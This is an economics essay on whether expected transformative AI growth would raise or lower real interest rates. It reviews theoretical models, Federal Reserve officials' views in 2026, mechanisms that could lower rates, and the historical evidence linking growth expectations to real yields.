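| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
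| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Expected growth alone raises the 30-year rate but leaves the one-year rate near its normal level. The race raises both, and it raises the one-year rate much more. Almost all of this effect comes from having a race at all, since moving λ from 1 to 4 adds at most three percentage points.

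To see why the interest rate rises, consider a household with a dollar to save. It can buy a bond, which pays the interest rate $r_b$. Or it can buy capital, such as a share in a factory, which pays the rental rate $r_k$: what the factory earns in production after wear and tear. In an ordinary model the two rates are equal, since otherwise everyone would buy the better asset. Here, capital also brings a bigger share of AI labour if AI arrives, and a bond doesn't. Households will hold both only if

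$$\beta\,(r_b - r_k)\,E[u'(c_{t+1})] = p\,\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\beta^i\, w_{t+i}\,u'(c_{t+i}).$$

The left side is the extra interest on the bond. On the right, $p$ is the chance that AI arrives next year, $w$ is the income from one share of AI labour, $u'(c)$ is the value of an extra unit of spending, and β is the weight that people give to next year compared with this one, set at 0.99. (The rental rate is treated as the same whether or not AI arrives next year.)

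The right side is large because the extra labour income lasts forever. With γ at 1, faster growth after arrival raises AI wages and lowers the value of an extra dollar at about the same rate, so each year counts almost as much as the one before it. With β at 0.99, the weights on those years add up to 99, so a 1% chance of arrival next year is worth about as much as one year of the extra income. The 30% growth rate has almost no effect on this result. People who expected AI to take over their wages but the economy to keep growing at 2% would compete for the extra income in much the same way.

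Households save much more as a result, and the extra capital lowers the rent each unit of capital earns. With Maresca's parameter values, the rental rate would fall from 2.8% when capital is worth 6.75 years of output to 1.5% when it is worth nine. The interest rate stays high, because at a lower rate every household would try to borrow without limit to buy capital. Since the households are identical, none ends up richer than the others, and they have all given up spending for nothing. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

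Under the Ramsey rule, interest rates rise with expected growth in spending, which explains why they can be high even when households save a lot, though high saving normally goes with low rates. Households save around 80% of output at the start of the race, so they spend very little and expect their spending to grow quickly. An interest rate of 9.85% corresponds to expected spending growth of about 9%.

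Nobody saves 80% of their income in reality, and Maresca calls the prediction extreme. The model also assumes that every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. I would put more weight on a third problem, which is that the formula counts capital but not bonds. If a rich household could sell its Treasuries on the day AI arrived and buy capital with the proceeds, bonds would carry the same advantage as capital. The gap between the two rates would close, and the extra saving would lower both. The model's prediction for Treasury yields therefore depends on whether households are competing for wealth in general or for particular assets, such as AI companies and data centres, that will be hard to buy later.

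The data show no sign of a full-strength race to invest in AI. The Federal Reserve's policy rate in November 2026 was between 3.75% and 4%, and core inflation in September was 3.1%, so the short-term real rate was under 1%. A central bank can temporarily keep short-term rates away from the level that saving and borrowing would otherwise produce, but hardly by ten percentage points.

### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

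Federal Reserve officials disagree about what the AI investment boom means for the interest rate they set. In February 2026, Governor Michael Barr argued in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) that companies would need more capital to use AI, and that households expecting higher wages would save less. Both changes raise the neutral rate. Shortages, for example of electricity for data centres, could also raise prices in the short term. Barr concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

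Barr's argument does not depend on explosive growth. He cites an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and warns in a footnote that new inventions may be necessary just to keep growth from slowing. He had already modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity.

Vice Chair Philip Jefferson argued in a July speech, *Navigating Economic Shocks* (2026), that AI's effect on inflation depends on timing. AI adds to demand when companies build data centres, and to supply when other companies learn to produce more with it. Inflation rises if the demand comes first and falls if the supply does. Jefferson also expected permanently faster productivity growth to raise the neutral rate, but he was less confident of this than Barr. The historical link between productivity growth and the neutral rate is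 noisy. AI could also widen inequality, which would push the rate down because more income would go to rich people, who save more of it.

By contrast, Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article in November 2025 that the Fed was underestimating AI, which he said would raise productivity and push inflation down. *Asia Business Daily* describes this as a case for cutting rates. A year later, at a conference in San Francisco, Warsh again said that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average, but he didn't mention inflation or the next rate decision, according to *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation risk* (Rugaber, 2026).

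The two sides are partly talking about different rates. Barr's claim is mainly about the neutral real rate, and Warsh's is about the rate the Fed should set while inflation is falling. A common rule of thumb, the Taylor rule, combines them. Leaving out its term for idle capacity, it sets the policy rate at the neutral real rate, plus inflation, plus half the gap between inflation and the 2% target. Suppose AI raises the neutral rate from 1% to 2%:

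| Situation (invented numbers) | Neutral real rate | Inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Supply grows first | 2% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Demand grows first | 2% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Once inflation is back at 2% | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

If supply rose before demand, Warsh would be right to cut rates for a while, even though Barr was right about the neutral rate. But the neutral rate ends up higher than before whether supply or demand rises first. Warsh's optimism about growth supports this conclusion, because under the Ramsey rule faster expected growth implies a higher neutral rate.

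During 2026 the demand came first. Asia Business Daily reported in May that the price of the most common type of memory chip had risen 17-fold in a year, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, according to Rugaber. Jefferson said in November that demand for memory and processor chips had outrun supply, and that AI would raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation Pressures* (2026). On the supply side, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026 at only 25%, according to the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*

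The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September under Warsh. By late November traders put the chance of another rise in December at 96%, according to UA.News' *Fed Vice Chair Jefferson says AI adds to inflation pressure* (2026). The war with Iran and its effect on energy prices had a lot to do with this, so it isn't a clean test of the argument about AI. Events have still followed the order Barr and Jefferson described, though Warsh's claim about the longer run remains open.

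Real rates can also rise when investors don't expect transformative AI. If they think data centres will keep inflation up, they will expect the Fed to keep short-term rates high, which raises yields on longer bonds too.

### When companies prefer to wait

Everything above assumes that companies that expect transformative AI will invest now, but they may hold back because money spent on a data centre is hard to recover. A company may finance one over many years, and new chips or customers elsewhere could make it obsolete before the financing ends. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares this risk to that of the telecom cables of the early 2000s, which became useful only after many of the companies that laid them had run into trouble.

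A company may gain by delaying a decision it can't undo. For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion and earn, after replacing its chips, either $1.6 billion or $0.6 billion a year for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth either $16 billion or $6 billion. The average is $11 billion, so building today gives an expected profit of $1 billion. If the company will learn next year which case it is in, it can wait and build only in the good case, where the profit is $16 billion minus the $10 billion cost. Its expected profit is then half of that $6 billion, discounted by a year, or about $2.7 billion. Waiting is therefore better, even though building today has a positive expected profit.

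*An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) works out a continuous version of this problem, in which the investor learns how fast profits are growing by watching them. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of an economy that AI gradually automates, also finds that uncertainty about how much computing power automation will take can make investment more cautious and lower total spending on AI. Investors who take transformative AI seriously could therefore still demand less capital this year than they would if they were sure when it would arrive, and the interest rate would be lower as a result.

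Waiting is much less attractive to a company with rivals. If a competitor would take three quarters of the profit while the company waits, the expected gain from waiting in the example falls to $0.7 billion, and building now is better. The hyperscalers are not waiting, and Alphabet has roughly doubled its spending.

Companies that use AI can often wait, unlike those building it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies deciding whether to adopt AI while it is still improving quickly. Besides adopting now or waiting, they can run a small trial, which teaches them how to use the technology without committing them to a system that may soon be out of date. Barr cites a McKinsey survey in which most companies using AI were still experimenting or running trials. If builders hurry and users take their time, demand will exceed supply for longer, so rates will stay up longer. But if users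 take too long, the expected returns that justified the builders' borrowing will fall, and companies will stop bidding for capital well before anyone knows whether AI is transformative.

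## How AI could lower interest rates

Faster growth, extinction risk and the demand for capital all push interest rates up. But Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell around major AI releases, and several economists have since proposed reasons why good news about AI might lower rates. Each proposal changes a different assumption behind the Ramsey rule, and some could offset the effect of a much larger boom than others. A mechanism that lowers the real rate by one point can offset a boom that adds one point to growth. Raising growth from 2% to 30% would add about 28 points to the real rate even with γ at 1, so only a mechanism that lowered rates by a similar amount could hide transformative AI in the strict sense.

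### Growth that bypasses the people who hold bonds

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household, but the real interest rate that bondholders accept depends on how they expect their own spending to change. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, workers who expect to spend 1% less each year will accept a real rate of zero, whether the rest of the economy grows at 2% or 11%.

Maresca, whose model of a race for wealth pushed rates up, reaches the opposite result in a second paper. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe real rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Workers live on their wages and can't buy shares. When AI threatens those wages, they "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve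 purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They put all of those savings into the safe asset, which lowers its yield.

Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The effect on interest rates depends a lot on who can buy capital. In the first model, every household can, so people who fear for their wages compete to own it. In the second, workers can buy only bonds.

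Shareholders who expect to get much richer should want to borrow at 0% to spend more or buy more shares, and their borrowing would push the rate back up unless they feared large losses or lenders refused them. The Ramsey rule with uncertainty gives a rough idea of how much risk it would take to deter them. With average growth of 11% and γ at 2, the rate is zero only if the standard deviation of shareholders' spending growth is about 34 percentage points a year. A share whose payouts moved in step with that spending would have to return about 23 points more than a bond. With γ at 5, the standard deviation is 21 points and the extra return 22. This calculation is far simpler than Maresca's model, but it suggests that the near-zero rate and the huge equity premium appear together because shareholders would borrow if shares didn't look very risky to them.

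The argument about workers requires their total wages to fall while output grows rapidly. Suppose workers now get 60% of national income. At 11% growth the economy is 2.8 times as large after ten years, so total wages fall only if the workers' share drops below about 21%. At 30% growth the share would have to drop below about 4%, and a transfer to workers of 5% of national income after ten years would be worth more than everything they earn today. In principle the interest rate could stay at zero at any growth rate, because it depends only on the savers' own prospects. But the faster the growth, the harder it is to believe that savers would expect to be poorer, unless they also expected governments to do almost nothing for them.

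Workers also need an income to save from. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that workers save a fixed fraction of their labour income. In its model, that income eventually vanishes if the tasks that need people disappear faster than the remaining human work gains in value. Workers' demand for bonds would then fade with their wages, so their saving could hold rates down before and during the change but not long after it. A zero real rate would also encourage governments and companies to issue more bonds, which would give workers more places to put their savings.

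A weaker version of the mechanism may already have operated for decades. Donaldson, Kim and Mehra, in *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, attribute the long fall in real rates to rising inequality, with a shrinking class of stockholders owning the capital. That fall came to a few percentage points over decades, the scale at which this sort of effect seems plausible.

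Maresca finds only a small negative effect on yields at every maturity, even when AI spreads quickly. One reason to expect a small effect is that a 2% rate can fall only 2 points before it reaches zero. If investors see a 50% chance that the real rate will drop from 2% to zero in ten years and stay there, a 30-year yield falls by about 0.7 points. If they instead see a 50% chance of 30% growth starting in ten years, and everyone shares in it, the bond loses about half its value and the yield rises by about 2.3 points. A modest number of investors who believe in the second scenario could therefore outweigh a larger number who believe in the first.

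### Capital owners who save more as they get richer

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, also divides the population in two, but here the owners of capital set the rate. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists own everything else and enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Andrews and Farboodi cite several studies in which wealthy households do spend a smaller share of what they have. The real rate in Caballero's model is

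$$r = \rho + g_c - \theta c,$$

where $c$ is the capitalists' spending, $g_c$ its growth rate, and θ (theta) the strength of their taste for wealth. The first two terms are the Ramsey rule with γ at 1. When the economy has settled down, $g_c$ is zero and capitalists spend exactly the income from their wealth $W$, so that $c = rW$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$r = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}.$$

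Capitalists accept a lower return as they get richer. AI makes them richer because data centres do work that people used to do, and the pay for that work goes to the data centres' owners.

With Caballero's numbers, which are illustrative and not estimates, the real interest rate is 3.0% in an economy that hasn't yet installed AI and 2.6% in one that has. The second economy has a third more capital and about 11% more output. Workers' share of income is 62% there, down from 67%, but their wages are nearly 4% higher.

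In Caballero's model, the economy moves from the first state to the second only if investors overestimate what AI capital will earn. Their optimism raises its price, so companies build more of it, and if they build enough before the optimism fades, the economy stays in the richer state. In the example, investors start out expecting AI capital to earn five percentage points a year more than it really does. The transition succeeds if this overestimate takes twenty years to halve, but if it takes one year, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it began.

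The real rate is higher during the boom, because it equals the actual return on capital plus the extra return that investors imagine, and it falls only afterward. If the real rate stayed at 4% for ten years and then settled at 2.6%, it would average 3.07% over thirty years, compared with 3.04% with no boom or later fall. Caballero interprets the fall in yields around AI releases as news about where the rate will eventually settle. This requires investors to expect a short or mild boom and to be confident that it won't end in a crash, which would return the rate to 3.0%.

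Growth of 30% would far outweigh this effect. In logs, 30% growth is 26%, so the formula gives a real rate of 7% + 26% − 4%, or about 29%. Caballero designed the model for an economy that settles at a new level, not for one that keeps growing. Taken literally, the formula implies that the last term grows along with the capitalists' spending, and that after about eight years of 30% growth it would bring the rate back down to 3% and then push it below zero. By the same formula, a century of 2% growth would have lowered real rates by 26 points, which did not happen. In the example, the rate falls by only half a point in total, so an extra half point of yearly growth in capitalists' spending would cancel the fall.

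### Government debt that becomes safer

The US government repays its bonds out of taxes, and faster growth brings in more tax. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron therefore argue that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter The Two Cents. Lenders would face less risk that the government defaults or lets inflation erode the debt.

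The argument depends on how differently taxes and spending respond to growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, estimates as a rule of thumb that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but spend only $43 billion less on benefits, about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Medicare costs depend mostly on how many people are old. A new pensioner's Social Security benefit depends on past wages but then rises only with prices, so faster growth raises pensions slowly, as new retirees replace old ones.

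The three economists value the debt as the sum of all future budget surpluses, discounted to today. On the CBO's forecasts the government runs deficits for the next thirty years, and they put the value of that period at minus $12.5 trillion. The debt's market value is $32.1 trillion, so investors must be counting on surpluses after 2055 that are worth $44.6 trillion today. With an extra 0.1 points of growth the sum becomes:

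| Trillions of dollars | CBO baseline | 0.1 points more growth |
|---|---|---|
| Surpluses to 2055 | −12.5 | −11.2 |
| Surpluses after 2055 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Value of the debt | 32.1 | 33.4 |

Bondholders gain $1.3 trillion, or 4%. This figure already accounts for higher interest rates, because the real rate in the calculation rises about one for one with productivity growth in the long run. If discount rates didn't change, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so the effect of growth on interest rates that Chow and colleagues describe removes roughly half of it.

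The post estimates in one place that this would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points, and in another by 101. Both estimates start from the same 4% rise in the value of the debt. The first implies that the debt gains about 5.8% in value for each percentage point that yields fall, and the second implies about 4%. Neither ratio applies to every bond. If every Treasury rose by 4%, the yield on a 10-year bond that pays 5% would fall by about half a percentage point, and the yield on a 30-year bond by about a quarter of a point. The post also splits the 101 basis points into lower expected inflation (39), a smaller term premium (44) and a greater willingness to pay for safe, easily sold bonds (17). Lower expected inflation would not change the yield on TIPS, so real yields would fall clearly less than nominal ones.

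The post is also inconsistent about taxes. It first gives a figure of 1.07% for the rise in revenue with every 1% of growth, but later makes the whole argument depend on a figure of 1.53%. If 1.07% is right, the gain comes mainly from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and progressive tax brackets hardly matter. If 1.53% is right, Congress could remove much of the gain by adjusting the brackets. The post treats tax cuts as the main danger either way, noting that the cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

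The calculation also assumes that bondholders receive the gain. A Treasury pays a fixed sum however rich the government becomes, so extra surpluses can raise its price only by reducing risks that already depress it. Once lenders feel safe, the rest of the money goes to taxpayers or to people who benefit from government spending. Even a small rise in growth could reach this limit. By the paper's estimate, half a point of extra growth would add $6.5 trillion, or 20%, to the value of the debt. At the sensitivity behind the paper's smaller figure, a gain that large would require yields to fall by more than three points, and it is hard to believe that investors charge the government nearly that much for risk.

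The limit also weakens their claim that bondholders gain from uncertainty about AI. They calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by only 87%. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond investment firm PIMCO, also compares the debt to an option. That comparison fits a claim on the government's surpluses, but a lender who can never receive more than the promised amount has much less to gain from a good surprise than to lose from a bad one.

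*Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* (Miller, Paron and Wachter, 2025) argues that falling inflation and default risk explain much of the long decline in government yields, and that default risk may have returned since the pandemic. If so, AI could lower yields by reducing that risk. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around AI releases, which makes it less likely that a drop in default risk explains why yields fell around those releases.

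*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, estimates that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the deficit by about 5% of national income by 2036, but that effects specific to AI could offset more than half of that reduction. People might live longer and collect pensions for longer. Displaced workers would need support, and income that moved from wages to profits would be taxed less. Higher interest rates and an AI arms race would also increase government spending.

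Other projections still show AI helping the budget. The Yale Budget Lab's estimates, reported in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), vary aid to displaced workers from $5,500 to $42,000 a year. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes the most extreme of these scenarios, in which many workers lose their jobs permanently and almost all the gains go to owners of capital. Columbia Gorge News gives the figures for that scenario.

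| Federal debt as a share of national income | Year | No AI boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Two Cents, 0.5 points more growth | 2055 | 172% | 124% |
| Axios, modest aid to displaced workers | 2035 | 118% | 108% |
| Axios, generous aid | 2035 | 118% | 112% |
| Dynan and colleagues, permanent job loss | 2056 | 175% | 126% |

The fear among workers that Maresca describes and safer government debt could exist together, but each weakens the other. Generous government support for displaced workers would ease that fear but leave less money for bondholders.

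Of all the mechanisms, safer debt best suits a small boom. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, lists forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth that include 0.1 percentage points from the CBO and 0.3 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. A boost in that range would ordinarily raise real rates by only a few tenths of a point, which safer debt could outweigh. At 30% growth, real rates would rise by about 28 points if they moved one-for-one with growth, while removing all default and inflation risk would lower rates by a few points at most.

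### Disasters that people survive

Bonds are most valuable to people who expect to be poor when the bonds pay out. PIMCO expects AI to increase demand for safe assets in the next few years, even if it eventually raises growth, partly because people will save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues showed that this can lower rates only if people think AI could leave them poorer than they would be without it.

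Suppose that each year there is a chance $p$ of a disaster that cuts everyone's spending by a fraction $b$. Survivors value an extra dollar $(1-b)^{-\gamma}$ times as much as before. If the bond still pays in full, the real rate is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - p\left[(1-b)^{-\gamma} - 1\right],$$

where $g$ is growth in years without a disaster. With γ at 2, a disaster that halves spending makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, so a 1% yearly risk of it lowers the rate by 3 points. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by 1 point. If AI might cause either, extinction would have to account for three quarters of the total risk before the two effects cancelled out. Someone who worries mostly about a terrible war, in which most people survive and live in poverty, should buy bonds, and someone who worries mostly about extinction should sell them.

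The table shows the yearly risk of disaster that would cancel out the effect of faster growth on the real rate, with γ at 2 and growth starting from 2%.

| Spending lost in the disaster | Growth rises to 5% | Growth rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 16% |
| Three quarters | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

The depth of the disaster matters far more than its probability. Investors would accept today's interest rates if they expected 30% growth and a 0.5% chance each year of losing 90% of their spending. The risk of a survivable disaster could therefore, in principle, keep expected growth of 30% from raising interest rates at all, as could the fears of Maresca's workers.

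But the risk of disaster lowers interest rates this much only if the government still repays its bonds afterward. If spending halves and the government repays only half of what it owes, the 1% risk lowers the rate by 1 point instead of 3. If it repays a quarter, the effect disappears. A government whose economy had shrunk by 90% would almost certainly default or print money, so its bonds would be of little use as insurance. The bottom row of the table is therefore the least believable, though it needs the lowest risk. It is more reasonable to assume that spending halves and the government stays solvent. In that case, offsetting the effect of 30% growth on interest rates would take a 16% risk of disaster each year, or about a four in five chance over a decade.

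At less extreme growth rates, risk can offset most of the rise in interest rates that growth would cause, even if no single catastrophe drives it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that would justify technology companies' spending. In one version, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, with great uncertainty. Their model separates risk aversion, set at 3, from people's wish to smooth spending over time, set so that each percentage point of growth alone adds a point to the interest rate. Growth alone would raise the safe rate by several points, but it rises by only about half a point, so an investor looking only at bond yields would easily miss the boom. The equity premium rises by about 3 points.

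The prospect of an AI boom could lower the safe interest rate as much as the prospect of a war, even if output soars, provided the people the boom impoverishes are the ones who hold the bonds. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) explains the price of AI shares by investors' fear that such a boom will displace their own spending. The mechanism is the same as Maresca's, with investors in place of workers.

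### Habits and new goods

In every calculation so far, people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Chow and colleagues allow that this may not hold if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, or if new goods keep extra money useful.

If people care how their spending compares with other people's, faster growth may not raise interest rates, depending on how they make the comparison. Suppose they care how many dollars they are ahead of or behind the average. If everyone becomes ten times richer, an extra dollar is worth as much to the average person as before, so the real rate stays at the level of impatience, 1% in these examples, whatever the growth rate. Now suppose they care about the ratio of their spending to the average. In a society ten times richer, an extra dollar improves that ratio by only a tenth as much, so its value falls as fast as it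 does with γ at 1, and 30% growth still means a real rate of about 31%. Most people probably think more in proportions than in dollars, since a $1,000 raise means much less to someone on $400,000 than to someone on $40,000. The dollar comparison is therefore a poor reason to think that low yields are consistent with expectations of fast growth.

New goods are the more serious possibility. Andrews and Farboodi cite models of them by Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024). In a simple version, a household divides its spending equally among all the kinds of goods on sale, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much it spends on each kind. If the number of kinds grows at rate $n$, the rule becomes

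$$r = \rho + \gamma(g - n).$$

With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the real rates are:

| Yearly growth in spending | No new kinds of goods | Kinds grow half as fast as spending | Kinds grow as fast as spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 15.2% | 1.0% |

Rapid growth in the number of new products could easily keep an acceleration to 5% growth from showing up in interest rates, because an interest rate of 3.5% is not unusual. The number of kinds of goods would have to grow almost exactly as fast as the economy to hide 30% growth. After ten years there would need to be about 14 times as many kinds as today, each as good a use of money as the existing ones. If the number of kinds grew half as fast as the economy, the interest rate would still be 15%, several times higher than any in Chow and colleagues' data.

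AI might speed up invention as much as production, so the two could keep pace for a while. But many AI-made products, such as software or entertainment, may cost almost nothing, and people have little reason to save for a new product that is nearly free. The products that would hold rates down are expensive ones that people can't buy yet and would be willing to wait for. For rates to fall below their starting level, growth in the variety of such products would have to speed up by more than growth in spending.

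## Whether faster growth has gone with higher real rates in the past

In theory, real interest rates could rise a lot, a little or not at all when people come to expect faster growth, so yields can serve as a signal about AI only if they have followed growth in practice. Economists have often looked for this link in historical data. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies that found a modest or even negative link, while Chow and colleagues, using newer kinds of data, found a clearly positive one.

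### The sceptical studies

Hamilton et al. (2016) compared safe real rates with trend growth in long US data series and in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich economies, since 1970. They used moving averages to estimate the trends in both, since these can't be observed directly. Higher trend growth went with higher real rates in some of their samples but not in others.

Kenneth West, one of the four co-authors, later worked with Kurt Lunsford to compare safe American real rates with more than thirty possible causes, mostly over 1890 to 2016. Roughly as theory predicts, rates were lower when more of the population was between 40 and 64, the ages at which people save most. Real rates did not rise with productivity growth. Bruce Hansen and Ananth Seshadri had already found in 2013 that American growth and real rates were, if anything, slightly negatively related over the long run.

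Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements used data for 19 countries going back to 1870. They found relationships that fitted the theory in some periods, particularly the last thirty years, but these disappeared over the full sample. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in how countries ran monetary policy.

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) went back furthest, to 1311. They found that long-term real rates drifted down for centuries, and concluded that productivity was not a convincing explanation. They found lasting breaks in the trend only around the Black Death and a wave of government defaults in 1557, and none at the Industrial Revolution.

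Transformative AI could be easier to detect in interest rates than the Industrial Revolution, the event that defines the term. Interest rates respond to the percentage-point change in growth, not the multiple. Growth rose about tenfold in the Industrial Revolution, but only from perhaps 0.1 or 0.2% a year to 1 or 2%. With γ at 1, that adds a point or two to the real rate over a century or more, whereas a tenfold rise from 3% to 30% adds 27 points. Chow and colleagues suspect that governments also became much safer borrowers over the centuries of the Industrial Revolution, which would have lowered rates and could easily have hidden the small rise.

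### Inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts

Chow and colleagues collected 10-year yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, starting in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada and 1999 for the United States. They measured expected growth with Consensus Economics surveys, which ask professional forecasters about the next ten years. The surveys took place twice a year until 2014 and have been quarterly since.

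Few countries issue inflation-linked bonds, so a second, larger sample uses the yields on ordinary bonds minus the forecasters' expected inflation. The survey data for this sample cover 89 countries over about thirty years. The rates in both samples are also reduced by an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government's default.

The table gives estimates from the 2023 version of the paper. Each number is the rise in the 10-year real rate, in percentage points, that went with one extra percentage point of expected yearly growth in consumption or GDP.

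| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All the estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes more than the comparisons of levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's default risk cancels out in changes. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher. The Ramsey rule with γ at 1 implies a full point.

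Some of the shortfall may arise because forecasts are a noisy measure of what investors believe, and this kind of noise pulls estimates towards zero. Also, if forecasters become more hopeful about Chile alone, foreign savers can lend to Chile, which limits the rise in Chilean rates. If the whole world expected an AI boom, there would be no outside lenders, so the response could well be larger than these estimates suggest.

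The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* lists companies' extra investment as a second channel from growth to real rates, besides people's wish to smooth their spending. A regression captures both channels, so 0.53 is not an estimate of γ alone.

Growth expectations also explain little of the movement in real rates. In the regressions on changes, they account for 1% to 10% of the variation. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the Ramsey rule is unlikely to be a complete explanation. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, estimate that real rates fell about 4.5 percentage points over recent decades and attribute only about one point of that to slower expected growth.

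Successive versions of the paper have reached the same conclusion. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, reprinted in climateerinvest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi write that the June 2026 version reports positive correlations between real rates and both expected and realised growth. It is harder to establish that growth expectations cause higher rates, since a third factor, such as a financial crisis, could lower both growth forecasts and yields. Chow and colleagues planned to address this by using news of valuable patents, which raises growth expectations for reasons that have little to do with interest rates, but the 2023 version contained no results from that test.

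Chow and colleagues' evidence on realised growth is weaker. They took the real yield on the last trading day of each year in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and compared it with average growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields were followed by faster growth, but the periods overlap heavily. American data from 1999 to 2022 allow only four 20-year comparisons, which cover nearly the same two decades. They also point out that the four economies tend to boom and slump together.

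### Why the answers differ

The sceptics mostly relied on the kind of statistical estimates of expected inflation that Chow and colleagues criticise. The usual method predicts inflation from its own recent past, which goes wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023 American prices had risen by 3.7% over the year, and a simple model of this kind would have predicted about the same for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. For a one-year bond yielding 5%, the first figure gives a real rate of 1.3% and the second gives 2.3%. A one-percentage-point error is as large as most of the differences in growth that these studies try to relate to interest rates.

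The maturity of the interest rate also affects the comparison with growth. Hamilton et al. studied the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to each other overnight. Like other short-term rates, it is often high just before the economy weakens, and averaging over several years removes only part of this effect. A 10-year yield depends much less on current central bank policy.

Several of the older studies also used actual growth, although interest rates can only respond to expected growth, and the two can differ for years. *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* uses stock analysts' forecasts of long-term growth. When analysts become more optimistic, both short- and long-term interest rates rise in the near term and fall later, which the paper links to booms built on mistaken expectations. Someone who compared rates with actual growth in such an episode might see high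 rates followed by disappointing growth and conclude that the theory was wrong, even though people had acted on their beliefs as it predicts. Similarly, a rise in yields would show that investors believed in an AI boom, but they could be mistaken.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement. Rogoff and colleagues used long-term rates, so maturity can't be the reason they found no link with productivity, though inflation and default risk might be. The choice of period may matter as much as the quality of the data. Nearly all of Chow and colleagues' observations come from the last three decades, when Borio and colleagues also found relationships that fitted the theory. Chow and colleagues measure real rates better than the older studies did, but they can't show that the link held before 1985, because governments had issued so few inflation-linked bonds by then. Their study is good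 evidence about modern financial markets, where AI would be priced.

### From 3% growth to 30%

The table extrapolates the estimates to an AI boom by multiplying each one by the rise in expected growth. It shows how much the 10-year real rate would rise if expected growth went up from 2%, using the lowest estimate, the average for changes and the highest.

| Rise in the real rate per extra point of growth | Expected growth of 5% | Expected growth of 30% |
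|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.6 points | 5 points |
| 0.53 | 1.6 points | 15 points |
| 0.99 | 3.0 points | 28 points |

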